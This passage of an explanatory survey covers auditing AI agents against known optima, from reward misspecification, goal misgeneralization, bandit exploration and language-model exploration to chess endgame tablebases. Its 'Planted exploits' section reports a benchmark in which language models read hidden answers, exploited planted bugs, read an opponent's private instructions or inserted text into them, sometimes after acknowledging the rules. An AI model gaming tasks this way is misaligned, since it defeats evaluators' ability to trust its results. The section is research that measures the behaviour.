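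Execution loss is a better explanation for the smaller models' failure in the island world, where the reward and the hidden score agree. The goal is worth 50, but these models learned to walk into the water, which ends the run and stops the loss of 1 per step. Reaching the goal would have given them a much higher reward, and one training run of the 14-billion-parameter version did find it.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

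The boat race compares a few finished agents. Karwowski and colleagues instead tracked how the true return changes as a policy gets steadily better at an imperfect reward. They used small grids, decision trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states, where a computer can solve for the best policy.

Instead of training agents for longer and longer, they calculated the policy at each level of what they call optimisation pressure. One of their two methods picks actions with probabilities

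P(a | s) ∝ exp( q*(s, a) / α )

with q* as before, but calculated for the imperfect reward. If two actions are worth 1 and 2 and α is 10, the policy picks the better one only about 1.1 times as often. If α is 0.1, it picks it about 22,000 times as often. Lowering α thus moves the policy smoothly from nearly random to optimal. The other method adds a bonus for randomness to the reward and gradually shrinks the bonus.

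For each problem they drew two random rewards, called one the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten imperfect rewards. They counted a drop whenever the true return at full pressure was below its highest value at any lower pressure. This happened in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, so drops were common but not the rule. The share depends on which problems and blends they chose, so it doesn't predict how often a reward written by engineers would fail.

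The reason is geometric, as a small example shows. A cleaning robot has ten minutes to divide between sweeping, dusting and standing idle. Its owner values a minute of sweeping at 2 and a minute of dusting at 1, but the written reward swaps these values. Before training, the robot sweeps for two minutes, dusts for two and idles for six.

| Stage | Sweeping (min) | Dusting (min) | Written return | True return |
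|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| No idle time left | 4 | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Full optimisation | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

At first, the written return rises fastest if the robot adds one minute of sweeping for every two of dusting. Both tasks are useful, so the true return rises too. After six minutes of this, the robot has no idle time left and can raise the written return further only by replacing sweeping with dusting. The true return then falls from 14 to 10.

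In larger problems, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its weighted visit counts, the same picture that underlies the theorem on hackable rewards. The possible policies together form a solid with flat faces. If the uphill directions of the written and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving uphill on the written reward also raises the true reward until the policy reaches a face. The policy then has to slide along the face, which may lower the true reward. A policy usually meets many faces on the way to the optimum, and it can turn the wrong way at each. If the written reward had valued sweeping at 3 and dusting at 2, the robot would have slid towards sweeping and the true return would have risen all the way to 20.

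Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop. If the designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, they should stop when the gain in written return per unit of distance moved drops below sin θ times the length of the written reward's direction. For the robot with the reversed reward, θ is about 37 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The gain per unit of distance is 2.24 while the robot is using up idle time and 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops it at the best point on its path, with a true return of 14.

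In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but its caution meant that on average it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem. For example, if the designers of the harmless 3-and-2 reward knew only that the angle was at most 37 degrees, the rule would stop the robot at a true return of 15.6 instead of 20. In practice, they would also need to estimate the angle, for example by asking experts to judge a sample of policies.

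### The moved coin

An agent can also fail when its reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained agents. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end.

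Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. Even without that change, the coin had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

"Run to the end" could mean running to the right or running to the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. But the part of the trained system that predicts future reward gave its highest value to the spot just in front of the wall, so an auditor who inferred the agent's goal from those predictions would have got it wrong.

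### Separating a wrong goal from incompetence

A low return alone can't show whether an agent has learned the wrong goal or is bad at the task. An auditor can tell the two apart by listing candidate goals, computing the best possible return for each, and comparing the agent's return under each goal with that best.

Suppose a mouse has learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-left corner. In a new maze, the cheese is six steps away and the corner is ten steps away in a different direction. Reaching a target on step d is worth 0.9 to the power d − 1, so the best possible return is 0.59 if the target is the cheese and 0.39 if it is the corner.

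| What the mouse does | Return for cheese (best 0.59) | Return for corner (best 0.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the cheese | 0.59 | 0 |
| Goes straight to the corner | 0 | 0.39 |
| Reaches the corner after 20 steps | 0 | 0.14 |
| Wanders and reaches neither | 0 | 0 |

The last three mice are equally bad at reaching the cheese. The corner column shows that one of them pursues the wrong goal, the corner, without any loss, while another is bad at reaching either. The mouse that takes 20 steps might have the wrong goal and poor skills, or it might have reached the corner by luck.

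As in the token world, one run is not enough to identify an agent's goal, because the goal of reaching the path's final square will often fit. Langosco and colleagues addressed this in a small grid by treating every accessible square as a possible goal. They calculated how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for one of these squares and if it were following an arbitrary rule that links squares to moves. A single goal can explain a whole path, while an arbitrary rule has to specify a move for each square. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9 percent that an agent that went to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7 percent for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different square. The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger worlds, where it is also hard to list all the plausible goals.

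### Training on the largest gaps

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used the optimality gap to prevent goal misgeneralization as well as to measure it. Their worlds include the maze with cheese in the corner. They prove that ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of mazes, can leave an agent with the wrong goal.

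Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average return is within 0.01 of the optimum. Training that stops once the average return is that close may produce this mouse. If the cheese is later away from the corner in every maze, the mouse may fail almost every time.

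The alternative is to minimise the largest expected gap that an adversary could produce by choosing the mazes:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

where Λ is a mix of mazes and G is the policy's average gap on it. Regret is another name for this gap, so researchers call the objective minimax regret. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in all of them, and the smallest possible value is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that value has an average gap of at most 0.01 on every mix of mazes, including ones it meets only after training.

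Real training only approximates this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that store the mazes with the largest gaps and train on them repeatedly, and a more advanced method that also makes small edits to those mazes. Measuring the gap requires the best possible return, which they either computed exactly from the shortest path or estimated as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that maze.

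With ordinary training, about 10 percent of the training mazes had to have the cheese away from the corner before the mice learned to go to the cheese. In a similar world, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 percent was enough. In the remaining failures, the mice scored badly for cheese and well for the corner, as a competent agent with the wrong goal would. All the gap-based methods worked in the corner maze when 1 percent of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The editing method with exact optima did best and worked well in all three worlds, even when only one training maze in 100,000 could expose the wrong goal. If there were no such mazes, it worked only when the edits could create them.

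Estimated optima were much less reliable. In the third world, the agent collects keys and earns reward by opening chests. Most training mazes had plenty of chests, but the rare ones had few, and the agent seldom earned a high return in those by chance. Its best result so far, used as the estimate, was therefore well below the true optimum. This made the gap look small, so the adversary chose the wrong mazes. The editing method did worse than ordinary training in this world. Tesar's reference for the Karlsruhe trams had the same weakness.

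The guarantee also depends on the reward being correct in the rare mazes. If it is wrong there, closing the gap will train the agent more thoroughly in the wrong behaviour.

### Planted exploits

Few language-model tasks have a second score as clear as laps round a track. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) therefore planted opportunities to cheat and recorded whether models took them. They used text games from the TextArena collection, such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave the player access to a simulated file system alongside the game.

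The files contain up to four temptations. In single-player games, one file may hold the answer, and another may show the game's code with a deliberate bug, such as letting the player put a large disk on top of a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi. In two-player games, the player may find the opponent's private instructions, or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads. A program flags each exploit, so nobody has to interpret the model's behaviour afterwards.

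Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games, with five runs per game and three rounds in each run. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model used the exploit at least once.

| Model | Hidden answer | Planted bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Inserting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
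| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |

The average over all models is 17.2 percent. Small differences mean little, because only five games have a planted bug and a single run can move a model's rate in that column by four points. The differences between columns are more informative, because they show that a model's record with one exploit is a poor guide to its behaviour with another. Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden answer in more than half of its runs but never inserted text for its opponent. Gemini 3.1 Pro inserted such text more than any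 other model but rarely used the bugs.

In separate experiments on five models, cheating generally increased as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under this pressure. In runs of ten Wordle games with a continuous memory, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

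A detector of planted exploits can miss any exploit that its designers didn't plant. If one of the original games has a bug, a model that exploits the bug counts as an honest winner. Roth and colleagues assume that the original games have no bugs, and warn that the method doesn't suit complex environments that already contain them.

A low rate of cheating may also mean that a model failed to find the exploits. When Roth and colleagues made the exploits harder to reach, models used them less, but that doesn't show that the models had become more honest. A model might also recognise a file of answers as bait and leave it alone, yet cheat where it doesn't suspect a test.

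The detector can also flag runs in which the model didn't mean to cheat. A weak player may put a large disk on a smaller one by mistake, which may partly explain why planted bugs have the highest average rate, at 34.8 percent. A model may also open a file out of curiosity, which the standard instructions don't forbid. Roth and colleagues answer that models often repeat an exploit, and that they sometimes acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. That is good evidence of deliberate cheating in those runs, but the flag alone doesn't provide it.

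A known optimum can reveal some exploits that nobody planted. Tower of Hanoi with five disks takes at least 31 moves, so an agent that solves it in 20 must have broken the rules. The same is true of an agent that succeeds at a task that can't be solved within the rules.

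## Learning tasks with a known best strategy

A Tower of Hanoi player can see every disk and plan the whole solution before the first move. In other tasks, the agent lacks a fact it needs, such as how often a slot machine pays, and has to use part of the run to find out. For some of these tasks, mathematicians have worked out the best way to learn, so an auditor can check whether an agent learns as well as possible.

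### The bandit problem

The standard example is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player repeatedly chooses between several options. Each option pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise pays nothing. The player doesn't know the probabilities and sees only the payouts of the options it picks. Picking the option that has paid best so far (exploitation) usually earns the most on the next choice, but trying another (exploration) may reveal a better option for all later choices.

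No strategy is best for every set of payouts, because a player who always chooses the same option earns the most possible whenever that option happens to be the best. The usual reference is therefore the *Bayes-optimal* strategy, which earns the highest average return over problems drawn from a stated distribution, called the prior. The backward calculation described earlier can find this strategy if the state includes what the player has learned so far.

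Suppose option A pays 0.55 per pull on average, and the player knows this. Option B has an unknown success rate, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After s successes and f failures, the expected payout of B is

m = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

so B starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one success and falls to 1/3 after one failure. If V(s, f, n) is the best expected return with n pulls left, it equals the larger of these two values:

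- for A: 0.55 + V(s, f, n − 1)
- for B: m + m V(s + 1, f, n − 1) + (1 − m) V(s, f + 1, n − 1)

With one pull left, A is better, by 0.55 to 0.50. With two pulls left, a player who tries B first can stay with it after a success and return to A after a failure:

0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

Taking A twice is worth 1.10, which is less than trying B first, so the player should try B even though it is expected to pay less on the first pull. With three pulls, the last two are worth 1.35 if B succeeds on the first pull and 1.10 if it fails. Starting with B is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.725, compared with 1.65 for taking A every time. The table extends the case to ten pulls.

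| Pulls | Best strategy | Never tries B | Knows B's rate from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.108 | 1.100 | 1.303 |
| 3 | 1.725 | 1.650 | 1.954 |
| 10 | 6.091 | 5.500 | 6.513 |

In the two-pull game, a player who never explores earns more than 99 percent of the optimum, although the best strategy always explores. An auditor comparing only returns would need about 60,000 runs of each player before a difference that small reached two standard errors, but could tell the players apart from the first pull of a single run. The loss from never exploring is larger in longer games: 4 percent of the optimum over three pulls, 10 percent over ten and almost 16 percent in the long run.

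The three-pull player's largest loss comes from its first pull. Taking A there loses 0.067, because a discovery on the first pull could still improve the next two. Taking A on the second pull loses 0.008, and taking it on the last loses nothing.

Bandit researchers usually measure regret relative to a player who already knows which option is better, shown in the last column of the table. By that measure, even the best strategy for two pulls has a regret of 0.19, and never trying B has a regret of 0.20. An auditor who reported the full 0.20 as a fault in the agent would be wrong, because the best strategy would have reduced it by only about 0.01.

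The Bayes-optimal strategy may not be what the designers want, either. As *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out, a Bayes-optimal player considers only expected return and is indifferent to risk. In the two-pull game, trying B first leaves the player with nothing 22.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.25 percent for taking A twice. Designers who mainly want to avoid ending up with nothing should prefer a player that never explores.

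### The Gittins index and its conditions

The backward calculation quickly becomes too large as options are added. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives a formula for the number of steps, which is about 1.1 billion for three options and 100 pulls. In 1974 John Gittins and David Jones published a solution to one version of the problem that needs far less computation. It gives each option a number, now called the *Gittins index*, that depends only on that option's record. The best strategy is always to pick the option with the highest index. For 100 pulls, the calculation then takes about 4,900 steps, however many options there are.

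The index is the steady payout at which a player would be indifferent between taking that payout forever and trying the option, with the freedom to stop trying it at any time. The same idea applies to the two-pull game above. If A paid λ, trying B first would be worth 0.5 + 0.333 + λ/2, and taking A twice would be worth 2λ. These are equal when λ is about 0.556, so B is barely worth trying when A pays 0.55. With three pulls, the break-even payout is 0.591.

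When the pulls never end but each counts 1 percent less than the one before, Villar and colleagues' table gives an untried option an index of 0.870, so it is worth trying even if a known option pays 0.86. The index falls to 0.701 after one failure, 0.567 after two and 0.470 after three. A player whose known option pays 0.55 should therefore abandon the new one if its first three tries all fail, but not sooner. An option with five successes and five failures has the same expected payout as an untried one, but its index is only 0.650 because the player has less left to learn about it.

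The theorem holds only if the pulls go on forever and each counts for a constant fraction of the one before. The player may also pick only one option at a time, the options must be independent, and an option must not change while the player is using another. A game with a fixed number of equally important pulls violates the first two conditions. On the last pull, for example, a player using the 0.870 would try B and lose 0.05 on average, because it has no later pull in which to use what it learns.

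An index calculated for the number of pulls remaining avoids that mistake but still isn't always optimal. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives a two-pull counterexample in which payouts vary continuously. The first option has an expected payout of 0, and the second is less uncertain. The index strategy chooses the second option when its expected payout exceeds about 0.082, but the best strategy chooses it only above about 0.116.

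There is an exception when only one option is unknown, as in the worked case. Lattimore credits a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin with proving that a finite-length index is then exactly optimal. With two unknown options, Lattimore found the index strategy almost indistinguishable from the best one over short games. The difference would seldom matter to a player, but is important to an auditor who calls one of the two strategies the optimum.

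The optimal strategy can still be computed exactly for small games. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a researcher programmed the backward calculation on a Univac computer in 1964, for two unknown options and 25 pulls. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) computes the optimum for up to 70 pulls and compares the finite-length index with it.

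### Training an agent to learn

*Meta-learning* trains an agent to keep learning during the test, whereas an ordinary trained agent follows a fixed policy. The agent usually has a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Every training run presents a new bandit problem, and the network receives its previous choice and the resulting payout as input. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it stores anything it learns about a new problem in its memory.

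If training draws problems from a fixed distribution and rewards average return, the best strategy it can produce is by definition the Bayes-optimal one for that distribution. How close does training come in practice?

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained agents on problems whose success rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and compared the agents with a player following the Gittins index. The table gives average total rewards over 1,000 problems.

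| Pulls | Options | Random choice | Gittins player | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The agent scored slightly higher than the Gittins player on most of the shorter games. It didn't beat the optimum, because the Gittins player was not optimal in games of fixed length, and Duan and colleagues also had to approximate its indices. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) explains that a trained agent can win short games by starting to exploit sooner.

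The result is clearer in the longest game with 50 options, where the agent earned about 25 less reward than the Gittins player. Anyone could have used the Gittins player's strategy, so the agent was at least that far from the optimum. It collected 95 percent of the Gittins player's reward, but scored only 88 percent on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the Gittins player scores 100.

To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins player's choices, and it performed as well as the Gittins player. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one it had learned by trial and error. A larger network would probably not have helped much.

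In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) ran a similar test with two options and 100 pulls. Their agents had less regret than two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins player. UCB adds a bonus to options it has seldom tried. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. When the researchers stopped giving the agents their payouts as input, performance fell to chance, which shows that the agents had been learning during the run.

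The results are averages over only the best five of 100 training settings. Tesar made a similar selection with the tram agents. Wang and colleagues also describe the Gittins index as optimal for games of fixed length, but Lattimore's counterexample contradicts this.

Agents were also trained on pairs of options whose success rates add up to 1. A failure on one option is then evidence that the other is better, so a player can learn about both by trying only one. Because the options aren't independent, the Gittins theorem doesn't apply, and a player who followed the index would explore more than necessary.

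### Comparing what agents remember

Two agents can earn nearly the same return in different ways. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, therefore compared both the behaviour and the internal computations of trained and Bayes-optimal agents. They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and four bandit problems with two options. Each run had 20 steps.

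The trained agents behaved almost identically to the references. Ten training runs on each task started differently but converged on nearly the same behaviour, and the agents also coped with runs of 30 steps. The evidence is strong for the prediction tasks because the researchers compared every forecast with the exact answer from Bayes' rule.

The evidence is weaker for the bandit tasks. The researchers compared only total rewards, because several strategies may be equally good, but agents that earn similar rewards can behave very differently. The reference strategy also followed the Gittins index in games that stopped after 20 pulls, so it was probably close to optimal but not exactly optimal.

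To compare the computations, Mikulik and colleagues treated each agent as a machine that moves between internal states. A Bayes-optimal bandit player needs only four numbers as its state, the successes and failures of each option. The trained network's memory has 512 numbers. One machine *simulates* another if some fixed translation turns every state of the other into one of its own, such that two conditions hold:

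- After the same input, the translated states still correspond.
- Corresponding states produce the same output.

Exact agreement is too much to expect from a neural network. The researchers first reduced the trained agent's memory to the few main directions that captured 88 to 97 percent of its variation. They then trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and measured the errors in states and outputs on 500 new runs.

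Translating the trained agent's states into Bayes-optimal ones worked very well, with small errors in both states and outputs. Translating in the other direction sometimes gave wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the trained agents remember more than they need. For a coin, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts and therefore the same Bayes-optimal state, but a network may store them as two different states. A translation from the Bayes-optimal state then can't recover which of the two the network was in.

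The state errors alone would have been misleading, because they were often low even for untrained networks. A large random network tends to produce a different pattern of activity for each history, so a translator can recover the counts from it. The outputs are better evidence, because an untrained network doesn't use what it stores to choose them.

The result depends on training reaching the optimum and on the network being able to represent it. When the researchers replaced the memory with a short window of recent steps, performance fell sharply. They caution that one or both conditions may not hold in more complex tasks.

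Language models use a different type of network, the transformer, which looks back over the whole input instead of carrying a single memory forward. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested small transformers on "Bayesian wind tunnels", artificial tasks in which a formula gives the exact Bayesian answer and there are provably too many cases to memorise. In some tasks the network has to rule out hypotheses, and in others it has to track a hidden state that changes over time.

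The transformers came within 0.0001 to 0.001 bits of the exact answers. By comparison, giving heads a 51 percent chance on a fair coin is an error of about 0.0003 bits. Simpler networks of the same capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. The tests show that transformers can learn Bayesian inference when training requires it. But the tests involve only prediction, and a bandit player must also decide what evidence to collect.

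### Alchemy, where agents failed to learn

*Alchemy*, a video game built to test meta-learning, is a much richer task. A player dips stones into potions to raise the stones' value, then drops them into a cauldron for points. Each game has ten rounds, with three stones and twelve potions per round. The potions' effects stay the same within a game but change between games, with 167,424 possible sets of rules. Some patterns hold in every game. For example, potions come in pairs with opposite effects, so a player who tests one potion also learns what its opposite does.

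*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) compared two strong learning algorithms of the time with hand-built players. The *ideal observer* tracks which rules are still possible and searches for the best actions. The *oracle* knows the rules from the start. A random player uses potions at random until a stone reaches its highest value.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
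| VMPO agent | 156.2 |
| VMPO agent, simplified version | 155.4 |
| Random player | 145.7 |
| IMPALA agent | 140.2 |

The ideal observer isn't strictly optimal, because it plans only to the end of the current round. But no learner should beat the oracle on average, so the true optimum is probably within about four points of the ideal observer's score. That is precise enough to judge the agents, since the better agent's score was only 8 percent of the way from the random player's to the ideal observer's.

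The simplified version replaced the pictures with lists of features and let the agent choose a stone and a potion directly. The score did not improve, even after a billion training games, so the agent's main difficulty was not interpreting images or controlling movement.

The agent's actions revealed almost everything about the rules, but it used as many potions in the last round as in the first, while the ideal observer needed fewer as it learned. Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's choices with two artificial strategies, one of which used the fact that potions come in opposite pairs. The agent's choices matched the other strategy more closely.

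When the researchers gave the agent the current rules as an extra input in the simplified game, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's, which shows that it could use the rules but had not learned to infer them. Adding a training task in which the network had to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present also brought the agent close to the ideal observer in that game, with no extra information during the test. The original failure therefore came from the training method, as in Duan and colleagues' longest game, and not from a limit on what the network could represent.

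### Language models as explorers

Unlike these agents, language models may not have been trained on bandit problems. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, described the problem in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and, before each choice, listed the results of all earlier pulls. In the main test, one of five options gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent.

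The models mostly failed, in one of two ways. Many settled on a poor option early and never tried the best one again. Others kept choosing all the options about equally often, whatever they had learned. The table shows some of the results for 100 pulls. It gives the median reward on a scale where 0 means always choosing a poor option and 1 means always choosing the best, although chance can push a result outside that range.

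| Player | Reward | Runs that never chose the best option in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% |
| Always the best average so far | 0.40 | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic instructions | 0.63 | 50% |
| GPT-4, enhanced instructions | 0.47 | 0% |

GPT-4 with basic instructions looks like the best player by reward, but there were only ten runs, and half of them abandoned the best option. The other half found that option quickly and stayed with it. Over 500 pulls, GPT-4's reward fell well below that of the standard algorithms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had expected rewards to be too noisy for short tests, so they also counted runs that abandoned the best option.

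The enhanced instructions suggested exploring, gave an average for each option instead of the list of results, and told the model to reason step by step. Of all the combinations tested, only GPT-4 with these instructions succeeded. Without the averages, it again abandoned the best option in some runs, so GPT-4's success depended partly on averages that another program had computed.

The study doesn't compute an exact optimum, which would take about 16 trillion steps for five independent options and 100 pulls, according to Villar and colleagues' formula. The standard algorithms are good references for long games, but comparing against them can't show how far even the successful version was from the best possible play.

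Later work has had mixed results. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews several studies from 2025. Nie and colleagues improved exploration with further training and help from standard algorithms. Zhang and colleagues found that models that reason before answering behave more like people in simple bandit problems but still explore poorly in more complex ones. Arumugam and Griffiths had a language model carry out the steps of a classical exploration algorithm, which worked much better than instructions alone.

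*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with an exact optimum, which makes it possible to measure how players collect evidence separately from how they use it. The player sees four buttons. One lights up red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, and otherwise they light up green. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some of them unavailable in each round, and then names the unusual one. Only the final answer counts. A single red light raises the probability that a button is the unusual one from 25 to 37.5 percent, and a single green light lowers it to about 6 percent.

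Exact computation shows that the best strategy is always to press the most probable button available and to name the most probable one at the end. It succeeds in 67.8 percent of games on average. If S* is this rate, S the player's own rate, and S_B the rate the player would have had by drawing the best conclusion from its own evidence, then

S* − S = [ S* − S_B ] + [ S_B − S ]

The first bracket is the loss from collecting poor evidence, and the second is the loss from using that evidence badly. This split is as useful for deciding what to fix as the similar split between design loss and execution loss.

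People succeeded in about 61 percent of games, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced the loss from using evidence poorly by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from collecting it poorly by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model collected worse evidence, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one.

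Without longer reasoning, GPT-5 chose which button to press almost regardless of what it had seen. With longer reasoning, the buttons it pressed late in a 15-round game had, on average, a 61 percent chance of being the unusual one, given the evidence so far. Some of the models' loss came from invalid answers, such as choosing an unavailable button. The computer prevented people from making that mistake, so the comparison slightly favours people.

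The names of the options can also matter. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested three models on bandit problems in which the names pointed either to the best option or to a wrong one. The table shows the results after nine turns with three options. Each range covers an abstract version of the task and versions about farming and clothing. A regret of 0 means the model always chose the best option.

| Model | Regret, helpful names | Regret, misleading names | Options tried, misleading names |
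|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 | 1.3–2.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 | 1.0–1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 | 2.9–3.0 |

A Bayes-optimal player whose prior is that names are usually informative would start with the option that sounds best, so trusting a helpful name isn't a mistake in itself. But such a player should also switch when the payouts are poor, and OLMo never tried a second option in the clothing version with misleading names. Gemini tried nearly every option. Its regret was therefore the lowest of the three when the names were misleading but the highest when they were helpful, so an auditor who tested only with helpful names would have ranked it last.

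## Solved games and puzzles

Chess, Nim and Tower of Hanoi involve no luck, unlike bandit problems. If such a game is small enough, a computer can find the correct moves in every position, and a single move can then prove that an agent has made a mistake.

### Endgame tablebases

A chess endgame tablebase lists every legal position with a given set of pieces, along with the result if both sides play perfectly. A computer builds it with the backward computation described earlier, which takes this form in chess:

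- Mark as lost every position in which the player to move is in checkmate.
- Mark as won every position with at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- Mark as lost every position that has legal moves, all of them to positions won for the opponent.
- Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Captures and pawn promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so the computer has to solve those endings first. It can also record the round in which it marked each position to show how long the win takes. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tablebase for seven pieces, counting the kings, as revoof announced in the Lichess chess site post *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the same backward method helped solve checkers, and the correct moves in an endgame can look artificial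 and counterintuitive.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that ordinary chess programs do not guarantee that most of their moves are optimal. Nobody knows what perfect play is in the opening or middlegame, so an auditor can measure a program's distance from it only in endgames.

### Leela Chess Zero against perfect play

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's neural network gives a probability for each move (its policy) and an estimate of the result (its value). A search then explores promising lines and averages the value estimates of the positions it reaches. They compared a weak network, only 60 training updates away from random play, with a strong one, testing each with its policy alone and with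 a search of 400 simulations per move.

A move counts as a mistake only if it changes the result, by turning a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The count excludes positions where every move leads to the same result, since including them would make the program look more accurate. The table gives mistakes per 100,000 positions in the four-piece endings.

| Pieces besides the kings | Weak, policy alone | Weak, with search | Strong, policy alone | Strong, with search |
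|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 8,546 | 620 | 150 | 1.8 |
| Queen against rook | 8,932 | 237 | 254 | 2.9 |
| Rook against rook | 7,296 | 251 | 10 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 10,034 | 882 | 441 | 8.9 |
| Pawn against queen | 10,411 | 1,087 | 142 | 0.3 |
| Pawn against rook | 11,663 | 1,099 | 240 | 3.6 |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, or about one in 29,000. It made none in three-piece endings. The weak network alone, after little training, preserved the result about 90 percent of the time. Haque and colleagues don't report how often a random move would have done so, so it is hard to say how much the network had learned.

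Mistakes were more common in unusual positions. Draws are rare in queen against rook endgames, and the strong network's policy made mistakes in about 2 percent of drawn positions, compared with 0.15 percent of won positions. Leela's training data probably included fewer draws of this kind, although nobody counted them.

Search usually corrected the policy. In one position the policy slightly preferred a queen move that only draws, but the value estimate was much higher after the winning move, and a few simulations were enough to switch to it. In another, policy and search both chose a king move that gives up the win, and Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a correct move. Search could also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In a third position the policy preferred a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a drawing king move because the estimate of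 that move's value was too high. With 2,700 simulations Leela played the pawn move again. An auditor who tested only one search length could attribute an error to the wrong part of the program.

Leela's training rewards the result of a game, so Leela loses nothing by taking longer to win. Suppose it could force checkmate in five moves but chooses a winning move after which checkmate takes nine. A spectator would call that a mistake, and so would an auditor who graded moves by the time to checkmate.

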